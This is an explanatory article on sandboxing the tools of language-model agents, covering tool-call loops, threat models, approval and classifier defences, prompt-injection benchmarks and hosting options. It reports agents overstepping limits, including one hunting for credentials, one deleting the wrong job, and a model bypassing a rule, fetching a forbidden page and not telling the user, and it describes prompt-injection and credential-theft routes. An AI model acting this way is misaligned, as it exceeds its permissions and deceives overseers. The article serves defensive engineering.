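# Sandboxing the tools of language-model agents when the model API does not isolate them

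## What a model API runs and what it leaves to the application

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Few developers who build products on such models run the models themselves. Most instead use an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another and gets replies. The developer's program sends text over the internet to a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which runs the model on its own servers and sends back the output.

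Text alone cannot look up an order or fix a bug, so a request to the model can also describe tools. Each description gives the tool's name, what it does, and the arguments it takes. The model can then answer with a tool call, a structured request that names one of the tools and fills in its arguments. A tool call is data and does nothing until a program reads it and carries it out. Developers call the program around the model a harness. It sends the requests, routes the tool calls, and returns the results. An agent is a model that works through a task in a harness, one tool call after another.

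A sandbox is an environment that limits what code can read, change and connect to, and how many resources it can use, regardless of how the code is written. The model API does not run most tools, so an agent has a sandbox for them only if the developer builds or rents one. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

### One tool call from start to finish

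The smallest published example comes from Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the manual page for a tool that lets a model use Bash, a program that reads typed commands and runs them. In the example, a developer's short application runs on a laptop or a rented server. It sends Anthropic a request containing a model name, a declaration that the bash tool is available, and a user's message asking for a list of the Python files in the current directory.

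On Anthropic's servers, the model produces a sentence for the user and a `tool_use` block. The block holds an identifier, the tool name `bash` and the command `ls *.py`, which lists every file whose name ends in ".py". The reply also includes a `stop_reason` field set to `tool_use`, so the application can tell that the model has stopped for a tool result before finishing its answer. Anthropic's part in this turn is now over, but the command has not run yet.

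The application takes the command out of the block and passes it to a bash session it started earlier on its own machine. Bash prints two names, `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`. The application wraps them in a `tool_result` block, adds the call's identifier, and sends a second request, which contains the whole conversation so far because the API keeps nothing between requests. The model receives the two file names as more text and either answers the user or produces another command. The application repeats the cycle as long as `stop_reason` is `tool_use`.

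| Step | What happens | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application sends the question and the list of tools | Developer's machine |
| 2 | The model produces the tool call `ls *.py` | Provider's servers |
| 3 | The application hands the command to bash, which lists the files | Developer's machine |
| 4 | The application sends back the file names with the conversation so far | Developer's machine |
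| 5 | The model answers, or produces the next tool call | Provider's servers |

Any effect on files, accounts or other computers comes from step 3. Listing files is harmless, but the same loop runs every command. In a longer example on the same page, the user wants a script that fetches a joke from a website. The model produces three commands, which install a software package, write a program to a file and run that program. Step 3 therefore downloads third-party code and executes code that the model wrote. One bash session stays open across all the calls, so changes made by one command, such as a new file or a changed setting, are still there for the next.

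### What a command can reach once it runs

A running program is a process. When the application starts bash, the operating system creates a process for it, and bash creates another to run `ls`. The kernel, the core of the operating system, manages hardware, files, memory and network connections for every program on the machine. Processes can't control the disk or the network card directly, so to open a file or a connection, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks whether the user account the process runs under has permission, then carries out the request or returns an error.

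The kernel checks permissions by the account a command runs under, regardless of who wrote the command. Bash normally runs under the same account as the application that started it, so a command from the model can read or delete anything the application can.

It may also pick up credentials, such as the passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a service. Programs often keep these in environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the processes it starts. The sample program in OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide to a tool that OpenAI has since retired, copies all of the application's environment variables into every command. Developers usually keep their OpenAI key in one of those variables, and when they do, every command the model writes can read it.

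Containers and virtual machines are two common kinds of sandbox. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel shows a restricted view of the system, typically with its own files, process list and network settings. The processes still make their system calls to the kernel of the host, the machine and operating system on which the sandbox runs, so a flaw in that kernel can undo the separation. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the host. Code that takes over the VM's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. VMs use more memory and start more slowly than containers, so engineers also build microVMs, which are stripped down to start quickly and use little memory.

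A sandbox restricts only the tools that run inside it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the built-in sandbox restricts bash commands, but the agent's own file tools run directly on the host. Knowing that an agent is "sandboxed" is therefore of little use without knowing which tools the sandbox covers.

Network traffic that leaves a sandbox is called egress, and it needs its own controls. A container can block access to every file on the host, but if the developer puts a customer database inside it and leaves the network open, code in the container can still send that database to any address on the internet. The usual remedy is an allowlist, which permits traffic to listed destinations and blocks everything else.

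### Who runs which tool

Anthropic sorts tools by where their code runs. It says that user-defined tools make up the vast majority of tool traffic. The developer writes both the description and the code for these tools. The model receives the description and the results, but never the code.

Anthropic also publishes tool descriptions for a few common jobs: keeping notes in a memory, running shell commands, editing files, and controlling a desktop or a browser. Its models call these tools more reliably than home-made equivalents because Anthropic trained them on thousands of successful runs with exactly these formats. The tools have official names and version numbers, but Anthropic does not run them. When the model requests an official bash call, the developer's application executes it, just as it would execute a call to a tool the developer invented. Both kinds are therefore client tools.

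Server tools are tools that the provider runs on its own machines. Anthropic's are web search, web fetch, code execution and a tool for finding other tools. A single request can trigger several searches or programs on Anthropic's machines before the application receives a reply. In the response, server calls appear in `server_tool_use` blocks with identifiers that begin with `srvtoolu_`, according to Anthropic's *Server tools*, whereas the identifier in the `ls *.py` example begins with `toolu_`. Developers can therefore tell from an agent's logs which calls ran on their own company's machines.

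OpenAI's *Shell* offers both arrangements in one tool. The model's commands run either in containers that OpenAI manages or in a local runtime "that you host and execute yourself", depending on one setting in the request. If the setting is `container_auto`, OpenAI starts a container for the job, by default with no outbound network access. If it is `local`, the application receives the commands and has to run them. Both modes use `shell_call` messages for the commands and `shell_call_output` messages for the results, so the code for handling them is similar. OpenAI's example of local mode is a request to find the largest PDF in the user's Documents folder. As the example suggests, people choose local mode so that the model can work with their own files, which its commands can then read.

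Computer-use tools let a model operate a screen, mouse and keyboard. All three companies leave execution to the application, except in separate hosted products. Google's *Computer use* describes a loop in which the application sends a screenshot and the model returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The application then performs the click with browser-automation software and sends back a new screenshot. OpenAI's version can confuse newcomers because each call arrives with the status "completed" before the application has performed the action. OpenAI explains that the status means the model has finished generating the call.

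Tools can also run on a third party's server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for such connections. When a developer connects a remote MCP server, OpenAI's API contacts it directly and adds the output to the conversation. The application may have to approve the call, but it does not run the tool. The tool runs wherever the server's operator has put it, so a sandbox around the developer's application does not restrict it.

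### Why the API cannot isolate a client tool

A sandbox has to sit between the code and anything the code could affect. The API is not in that position for a client tool, because it only sends text and later receives text. The application manages the shell session, including when it starts, how long it lasts and when it restarts. API requests do not carry any part of the session. Similarly, continuing a conversation with OpenAI's computer-use tool does not restore the browser session or its logins, because they are kept in an environment outside the API.

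The API cannot verify that a command ran. An application could refuse `ls *.py`, alter it, or make up two file names, and the model would receive text of the same form in each case. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, when a request includes that tool, the API adds a passage to the model's instructions stating that the model has access to "a sandboxed computing environment". The API cannot check whether this is true. The developer may have set up a locked-down virtual machine or may have connected the tool to an office desktop with the company's email open.

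Providers still influence which calls the model makes. Google's replies may include a safety decision that marks an action as allowed, blocked or needing the user's confirmation. The developer's code has to read that decision and enforce it. Google cannot stop the action itself, so it relies on its terms of service, which forbid developers to bypass a request for confirmation, according to Google's *Computer Use model and tool*.

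Other measures address prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. The tool-call loop makes this possible. In step 4 the application sends the model whatever the tool returned, which may be a web page or file that a stranger wrote. In step 5 the model may produce a new command based on that text, and the application then runs the command with its own permissions. A person with no access to the developer's machine can therefore influence what runs there by writing text that a tool later fetches.

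Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands in content it reads, even when they conflict with the developer's instructions. The company trains its models to resist these commands and runs classifiers that scan the results of computer-use tools for likely prompt injections and steer the model to check where an instruction came from. Google offers a scan of screenshots that blocks execution when it finds hidden instructions, but the developer has to switch it on. These measures should reduce the number of bad tool calls, but they don't limit the damage if one gets through and the application runs it.

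The application could inspect each command before running it. Anthropic's bash page supplies a sample check that permits nine simple commands and rejects the symbols that chain commands together. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Bash tool* called this check "a first line of defense". By November the page called it "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary" and added that "the real control is isolation". The later description is better because the check splits a command into words by simpler rules than the shell uses to interpret it, so some commands that should be refused get past the check. The check is also too strict for real work. It would reject all three commands in the page's own joke example, and a developer who loosens it until they pass lets the model run any program it can write.

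### Whom the provider's sandbox protects

Providers do isolate the code that they run themselves. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a container with one processor, 5 GiB of memory, 5 GiB of disk space and no internet access, isolated from other containers and from the host system, which is Anthropic's machine. A company that runs programs written on behalf of many customers needs this isolation to protect its own servers and to keep the programs away from one another, whether or not it cares about the safety of its customers' computers.

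Running code at Anthropic also protects the caller, because that code cannot delete files on the caller's machines. That protection does not extend to client tools in the same request. If the developer enables both code execution and the bash tool, the model can use two computers, Anthropic's container and another with whatever protection the developer gave it. Files and variables do not pass between them, and Anthropic warns that Claude can use the wrong one or act as if the two shared their contents. A developer can end up with both unintentionally, because the current web search and web fetch tools enable code execution automatically. Someone who adds web search to an agent that already has a shell could easily read about the sandboxed container in the documentation and wrongly assume that the shell runs there.

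The provider's isolation also does not keep the caller's information private. In *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic warns of data exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of data to an outsider, whenever the model handles untrusted text alongside sensitive material. Anthropic runs this tool on its own servers, but the sensitive material is already in the conversation, and a web request can carry it out. To reduce the risk, Anthropic lets the model fetch only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned, but it says that some risk remains.

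Anthropic supplies the sandbox when it develops the application. In its chat product, claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on isolated servers. A drawback, Anthropic notes, is that the agent cannot access the user's own files. Many developers choose client tools to get that access. OpenAI recommends its local mode for work that needs control over the filesystem or a connection to internal tools. Providers now sell hosted environments that offer more of this access, but an agent that must work on a company's own systems still needs a way into them, and the developer has to decide how much access to allow.

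### The providers' warnings and their sample code

The three companies agree that a sandbox is needed. OpenAI tells developers using its shell tool to always "sandbox execution" and to set explicit limits on files, network, memory and time. It also tells them to enforce their own time limit on a command even when the model suggests one. Anthropic put a boxed warning in the April version of its bash page that the tool "provides direct system access". Anthropic's *Computer use tool* suggests several precautions, including a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. Google wants developers to run the agent "in a sandboxed VM or container".

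Much of the sample code on the same pages takes none of these precautions. The programs in OpenAI's current shell guide pass the model's command directly to the operating system's shell, restricted only by a time limit. The older OpenAI guide has the comment "here we just trust the command!" beside the corresponding line. Anthropic's sample starts bash directly on the machine where the application runs. Google's sample opens a browser on that machine, under a comment that production use calls for a sandboxed environment.

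The older OpenAI guide says that it leaves out security checks for brevity. Google and Anthropic both publish fuller reference implementations of computer use that run in Docker containers, and OpenAI has a desktop example that keeps the host's files and credentials out of the container. But a newcomer is likely to paste in the short sample first. The agent then lists the files without an error, and the API's replies would look the same if a sandbox were there. One of OpenAI's computer-use samples sends the model's code to a function named `execute_in_sandbox`, but the developer has to provide the environment where that code runs, including its time limits and permission rules.

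## Deciding what the sandbox must protect against

Before choosing a container or a virtual machine, a developer needs to list what the firm must not lose, leak or see altered, and the ways an agent could cause that harm. Security engineers call this a threat model. It also helps the firm decide whether a sandbox is justified, since the firm could instead filter the agent's commands, ask a person to approve them, or trust the model to behave.

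### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) sorts the dangers by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outside attacker.

User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. A user may tell the agent to bypass a check that annoys them, or to run a destructive command they don't understand. The sandbox therefore has to enforce its restrictions even against the agent's own user, and the user's consent can't be enough to lift them. A service with many customers must also isolate their sessions from one another.

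Model misbehaviour means that the agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal log. One agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. Another, when a user said "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but they are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic monitored its own use of Claude Opus 5 before the model's release in July 2026 and saw attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. In one case the model reasoned that a rule in its instructions didn't apply, fetched a web page by a method the rule prohibited, and did not tell the user. Any list of forbidden actions will have gaps, so it is safer to start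 from no access and add what the task requires.

Outside attackers can use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the harness and its network connections, so the developer has to distrust the text an agent reads as much as the code it downloads. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to a user account on a shared computer, an untrusted party whose every request the system must check. They examined four popular open-source agents and found that all of them mix trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. Safety instructions in that input are only guidance, because later text can override them. The software consultancy Scott Logic adds that a company hosting the model, or an intruder in its systems, could insert tool calls into the replies, and an unprotected harness would run them.

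The sandbox does not need to distinguish between these causes, because a credential that never enters it can't leak from it, whatever the cause. The developer can therefore write one set of requirements, organized by asset, and apply it to all code.

### A spreadsheet agent and its requirements

Suppose a firm runs an agent that analyses spreadsheets for its customers. A customer uploads a file and asks a question about it. The model writes Python to find the answer, and the harness runs the code. Some programs need packages of other people's code, which the agent downloads from a public collection. At the end, the agent posts its results to one internal reporting service. The agent handles 2,000 sessions in an eight-hour day. Each session lasts 12 minutes and takes 15 commands, so the firm runs 30,000 commands a day, about one a second, with an average of 50 sessions open at a time.

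The sandbox must protect the spreadsheets, which may hold payrolls or sales figures from customers who compete with each other. It must also protect the firm's credentials, including its key for the model API and the token that lets the agent post results. The reporting service needs protection because staff rely on its figures, and so do other internal systems, which may accept connections from any machine on the same network. The sandbox must also protect computing capacity, because one runaway program could leave too little for the other 49 sessions, and a stranger who gained control of a session could use it to attack somebody else from the firm's address.

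All three sources of harm apply here. A customer may be hostile, the model may misread a request, and an honest customer may upload a file in which a supplier has hidden instructions in a cell. Packages written by strangers will also run inside the session.

| Asset | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Customers' spreadsheets | Code can read only its own session's file, and no copy in the sandbox outlasts the session |
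| Credentials | Code cannot read any key or token that works outside its session |
| Reporting service | Code can submit its own session's results but cannot read or change other reports |
| Internal network and internet | Code can connect only to the reporting service and one approved source of packages |
| Host and harness | Code cannot read or alter the host's files or the harness |
| Computing capacity | The sandbox stops any session that exceeds fixed limits on time, memory, processor use or disk space |

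A tester can check each requirement by trying to break it from inside a session. Allowing the package source is a compromise, because a stricter firm would allow no outside code. This agent needs outside code to do its job, so the other requirements have to hold even when it runs code that strangers wrote.

### Filtering commands before they run

A command filter, such as the nine-command sample for Anthropic's bash tool, is the easiest alternative to isolation. Anthropic calls its sample a tripwire, partly because the filter interprets some commands incorrectly.

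Better parsing would not turn the filter into a boundary, because a command's name is a poor guide to its effects. For example, `find`, one of the nine permitted commands, can delete the files it finds. More importantly, the spreadsheet agent needs Python, which is not on the list. Once the firm adds it, the filter will allow a program that copies every file within reach as well as one that totals a column, because both start with the same permitted word. As Scott Logic points out, such a check controls only whether a program may start, not what it does afterwards. The firm could also inspect the program's text, but the program may load packages whose text the filter has not checked.

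People also loosen filters that get in their way. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of those rules allow any code in a language such as Python, which the company considers practically the same as allowing any command.

### Asking a person to approve each command

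At launch, Claude Code required users to approve every file change, shell command and network connection. By May 2026, Anthropic's usage records showed that users approved about 93% of these requests. At that rate, people watching the spreadsheet agent would approve 27,900 of its 30,000 daily commands and refuse 2,100. If each decision took ten seconds, reviewing them all would take 83 hours a day, more than the full-time work of ten people.

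Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 provides more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what the study measured. Once in each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each of the ten people watching the spreadsheet agent would reach 50 requests in under ten minutes.

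A firm's reviewers might well be more careful than the testers, who worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than a firm guarding its customers' data. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing approvals with a classifier. But even reviewers who caught five times as many dangerous commands would still let almost a third through.

In the same August data, users approved 97% of single permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. Plans are probably easier to judge than shell commands, and they come up less often. Asking for approval therefore makes more sense for a few consequential steps, such as irreversible actions.

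The firm would also have to decide who approves the code. Its customers know their spreadsheets, but few could judge a page of Python, and a hostile customer would approve harmful code. Anthropic faced the first problem with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office workers. It decided that these users should not have to judge shell commands, and put the agent's code in a virtual machine.

### Relying on the model and on classifiers

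The remaining alternative is to rely on the model's training and on the provider's classifiers, which are usually models themselves. Testers measure resistance to prompt injection by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads and counting how often it follows them. In May 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Single attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5–6% of the time.

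Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work across many models.

| Model | Benchmark | Success in one attempt | Success over several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Older | About 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 |
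| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |

Attacks on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, so switching models can greatly change the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it covers. However, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so better resistance to outside attackers may not reduce misuse by users.

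The spreadsheet agent runs 2,000 sessions a day. If each session contained one attack and 0.1% of attacks succeeded, two would succeed every day, but that assumes a very hostile set of customers. If only one session in 100 contained an attack, the firm would face 20 attacks a day, and one would succeed about every 50 working days. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, about three attacks would succeed in a five-day week.

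These sums give a sense of scale, but the firm can't work out its own risk from a benchmark. Adaptive tests overestimate the risk because the attacker practises on the exact scenarios and gets many tries, whereas a real attacker seldom knows the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. Tests that use a fixed collection of known attacks underestimate it, because a model can resist all of them and still be vulnerable to a new one.

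Deployments also differ widely in how often attacks succeed, which an average doesn't show. In one set of coding tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded against Opus 5 in only 0.56% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios and never in the other 27. The firm can't know in advance which group its agent resembles.

A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic reported that in July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to inject instructions into Claude models with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on, and none succeeded. By the usual statistical rule, if the attempts were independent, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the attempts were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, and the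 attackers had tuned them against the older Opus 4.7. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

None of these figures covers harm that the model causes unprompted. Anthropic built auto mode to address such harm by replacing the human approver with a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or tool results, which could contain planted instructions. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about each flagged action and either blocks or allows it.

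In May 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode caught 83% of overeager actions. That figure comes from only 52 real cases, of which a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about nine, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which would be about 120 commands a day for the spreadsheet agent.

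Later results depend heavily on the test. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with the 1,053 testers. It missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had designed to defeat it. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate over 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside its project without running the classifier. To find its own miss rate, a firm will have to measure it on its own agent's work.

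### When the user delivers the attack

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested a different route to the agent in a controlled internal exercise. The researcher emailed an employee what looked like a colleague's ordinary request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine set-up, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic reported that when the team ran it 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

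The 25 runs repeated one prompt, so they show how reliably that prompt worked, not how often phishing succeeds in general. Their results differ from the 0.1% because injection benchmarks test whether a model obeys a stranger's text in a file or web page, while here the instruction came from the user. The model and its classifiers judge what is allowed by what the user wants, so they had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script. It concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credential files out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing connection.

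The spreadsheet agent has the same weakness. Its customers supply both the file and the request, and a prompt that a customer pastes in from an email has the same authority as one the customer wrote.

### Keeping the weaker defences as extra layers

Anthropic argues that isolation is still worth the trouble, even though the newest injection results are encouraging, because the damage a failure could do matters as well as its chance of happening. Engineers call that possible damage the blast radius. Better training has steadily lowered the chance of a failure. Filters, approvals and classifiers also lower the chance, but they don't reduce the possible damage, which has grown because people give more capable agents more access. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

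They are still worth keeping, because a sandbox may have flaws and an attack that the model ignores can't exploit them. In browser tests, Anthropic found that 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 alone and none did with auto mode on. Extra layers don't always help that much. When Anthropic added a scan of tool results to its coding tests, the success rate fell from 0.56% to 0.18% against Opus 5, but only from 0.45% to 0.41% against Claude Mythos 5. Multiplying the miss rates of a firm's defences together can therefore understate the risk, because an attack that gets past one may be more likely to get past the next.

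The harness can add another layer of protection by fixing the agent's plan in advance. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that the model write its full plan before it reads any outside material, so that a planted instruction can't add a step. The instruction can still corrupt the data passed between planned steps, so the paper also recommends sandboxed execution, tools limited to the current step, and human approval for high-risk actions.

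Isolation also makes the other layers easier to run. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84% because commands inside the sandbox no longer needed individual approval. The same reduction would leave the spreadsheet firm with 4,800 requests a day. That is still too many to read carefully, but the firm could cut the number further by asking only about actions that reach outside the sandbox.

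An agent can do harm using only the access its task requires. Suppose a spreadsheet contains a hidden instruction to report a loss as a profit. The agent can obey using only the customer's file and the reporting service, and the sandbox permits both. The firm then depends on the model to ignore the instruction, or on somebody to notice the wrong figure.

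## Choosing who hosts the place where tools run

The firm with the spreadsheet agent could rent a sandbox for the agent's Python from the model provider or a specialist company, build one on its own servers, or install the agent on its customers' computers. The choice determines who fixes flaws in the sandbox, who controls its network connections, and which companies hold copies of the customers' files.

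### What providers began to offer in 2026

OpenAI already had a hosted tool that ran only Python. In March 2026 it added a hosted version of its shell tool, which can also run other languages and start servers (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, *From model to agent*, 2026). Anthropic followed in April with Managed Agents, a service that runs both the harness and the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes its design. The Decoder reported that at launch the service ran only on Anthropic's own machines.

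Both companies then began letting customers move the sandbox elsewhere. OpenAI added sandbox support to its Agents SDK, a library for building a harness that runs inside the developer's application, according to OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026). Anthropic let Managed Agents customers supply their own sandboxes, a change that KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) dates to May. In September, OpenAI introduced a service in which it runs the harness and the customer picks the machine, described in *Introducing the Agents API* (2026). Most recently, Anthropic introduced a private beta in which the customer runs everything except the model, according to its *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026).

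| Date in 2026 | Release | Who runs the harness | Where the sandbox can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | OpenAI's hosted shell | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| April | Anthropic's Managed Agents | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 15 April | Sandboxes in OpenAI's Agents SDK | Developer | Developer's machines or a specialist service |
| May | Self-hosted sandboxes for Managed Agents | Anthropic | Also the customer's machines or a specialist service |
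| 10 September | OpenAI's Agents API | OpenAI | OpenAI, the customer's machines or a specialist service |
| 12 November | Self-hosted Managed Agents | Customer | Customer's machines |

### Keeping the harness out of the sandbox

All of these products separate the harness from the sandbox. In OpenAI's guide to sandbox agents, the harness calls the model, routes tool calls, handles approvals, billing and audit logs, and keeps the records needed to resume after a failure. The sandbox holds the files and installed packages and runs the commands, with only the narrow credentials those commands need.

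Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that put the harness, the session log and the code Claude wrote in one container. This was simple because the harness could edit files directly and the engineers didn't have to design connections between components. But when a container failed, the session was lost. When one froze, the engineers could not tell a harness bug from a network fault. They could investigate only by opening a shell inside the container, which often held a user's data.

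The shared container also held access tokens. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker with those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic could have narrowed what each token allowed, but it did not want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. It moved the harness out of the container so that generated code could no longer reach the tokens.

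The harness now handles a failed container like any other tool error and can start a replacement. If the harness itself crashes, a new one resumes from the session log. For tools that use MCP, a proxy (a program that relays requests) fetches the credential from a vault outside the sandbox and calls the service itself. Sessions also became faster because they no longer wait for a container they may never use. The median wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by more than 90%.

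Anthropic promises the proxy's protection only for MCP tools and "supported API calls" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*). A developer therefore needs to check how the agent logs in to anything else.

Approvals should be handled outside the sandbox for much the same reason as credentials. Suppose the harness needs a person's approval before it posts a report, but shares a container and a user account with the agent's code. That code could remove the approval step from the harness or alter the log afterwards. If the harness runs elsewhere, the code can only submit a request and wait. OpenAI says that running both in one place is convenient for a prototype, but recommends separating them for sensitive work.

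### Why Cowork's agent loop left its virtual machine

Claude Cowork is a counterexample, because Anthropic had a security reason for putting its harness inside the sandbox. The first version ran the agent loop (the part of the harness that calls the model and acts on its replies) in a virtual machine (VM) on the user's computer, alongside the agent's code. The user's credentials stayed outside the VM, in the host's password store, and the VM received only a token limited to one session. This avoided much of the credential problem that Managed Agents had.

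In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can cause that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork's original design had no such process, so no component could exempt a command from the sandbox.

Anthropic moved the loop out anyway, for reliability. Whenever the VM failed to start, all of Cowork stopped working. With the loop on the host, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. The VM still runs the agent's code and controls that code's access to files and the network, so Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal.

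That judgment is reasonable as long as the loop can only pass commands into the VM. If the loop can also run commands on the host, it can make the exceptions that the original design was meant to rule out. Either way, the program that processes text from strangers now runs on the user's computer, so a flaw in it matters more than before.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM. This probably gave up more protection, since the model can still call the servers but the VM no longer contains them. They had been hard to audit inside the VM, they broke when it was due an update, and some needed to reach databases or other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

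### The four hosts compared

| | Model provider | Specialist service | Own infrastructure | User's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who patches it | Provider, except for packages the developer adds | Service patches the machines, developer maintains the software image | Developer | User or the user's IT department |
| Who sets network rules | Developer, within the provider's options | Developer, often through a programmable proxy | Developer, in its own firewall | Application's maker and local administrators |
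| Where the working files are | Provider | Service | Developer | User |
| What it can reach | Internet hosts the rules allow, and private systems through a tunnel | The same, or a private network joined to the service | Anything the developer's network allows | Folders and local programs the user shares |
| What it costs | Usage fees | Usage fees to a second company | Machines and staff | No hosting fee, but support for many different computers |

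Whichever host the developer picks, the text that tools return goes to the company that runs the model. For example, a program that prints a payroll column sends the model every salary, whereas one that prints only the column's total sends a single number.

Letting **the model provider** host the tools is the least work for the developer. Anthropic gives each session a fresh Linux container, and sessions do not share files, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*. The developer chooses between `limited` networking, which starts with no permitted hosts, and `unrestricted`, which blocks only what is on a general safety list. OpenAI offers three network settings for sandboxes in its Agents API and leaves the network open by default. On Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI's hosted shell has no outbound access, according to Microsoft's *Use the shell tool with the Azure OpenAI Responses API*.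 So a developer who moves an agent between these products has to set the network rules again.

By default, code in Google's sandbox can reach only public internet addresses. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, the sandbox contains no "ambient" credentials, meaning ones that any program on the machine can use. If the developer attaches stored files, the sandbox gets a token that works only for the chosen directories.

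Anthropic's customers can use an MCP tunnel to reach a private system from a hosted sandbox. The customer runs a small gateway that opens an encrypted outgoing connection, so the firewall does not have to accept incoming ones. Anthropic introduced these tunnels, which are still a research preview, alongside self-hosted sandboxes in *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

The main drawback is data storage. Anthropic keeps the conversation, the state of the sandbox and its outputs until the customer deletes them, according to its *Claude Managed Agents overview*. The service therefore cannot be covered by a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not keep the content of requests, or by the contract that US health privacy law requires. Microsoft deletes its containers an hour after creating them. OpenAI may delete a sandbox after an hour without contact, but keeps finished output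 files available for download.

A **specialist service** such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel can supply the machine while the model provider or the developer runs the harness. Modal offers GPUs and says it can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. Daytona can pause a sandbox and restore it later. Cloudflare and Vercel add credentials to outgoing requests at the network boundary, so code in the sandbox never holds them. Blaxel says it doesn't charge for active computing while a sandbox is on standby, which could save money when an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model.

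Using a specialist host also makes it easier to change models. Seven services are listed in both Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* and OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, and OpenAI's Agents SDK lets a developer swap services without rewriting the agent. But another company then handles the files, and the developer has another contract and set of security settings to check.

Code that runs on **the developer's own infrastructure** can use internal databases and tools directly, and the security team can apply the firewalls and monitoring it already has. With Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes, a program called a worker collects sessions from a queue at Anthropic, runs each tool call on the customer's machine and sends back the result. The files stay with the customer, but Anthropic still stores the conversation.

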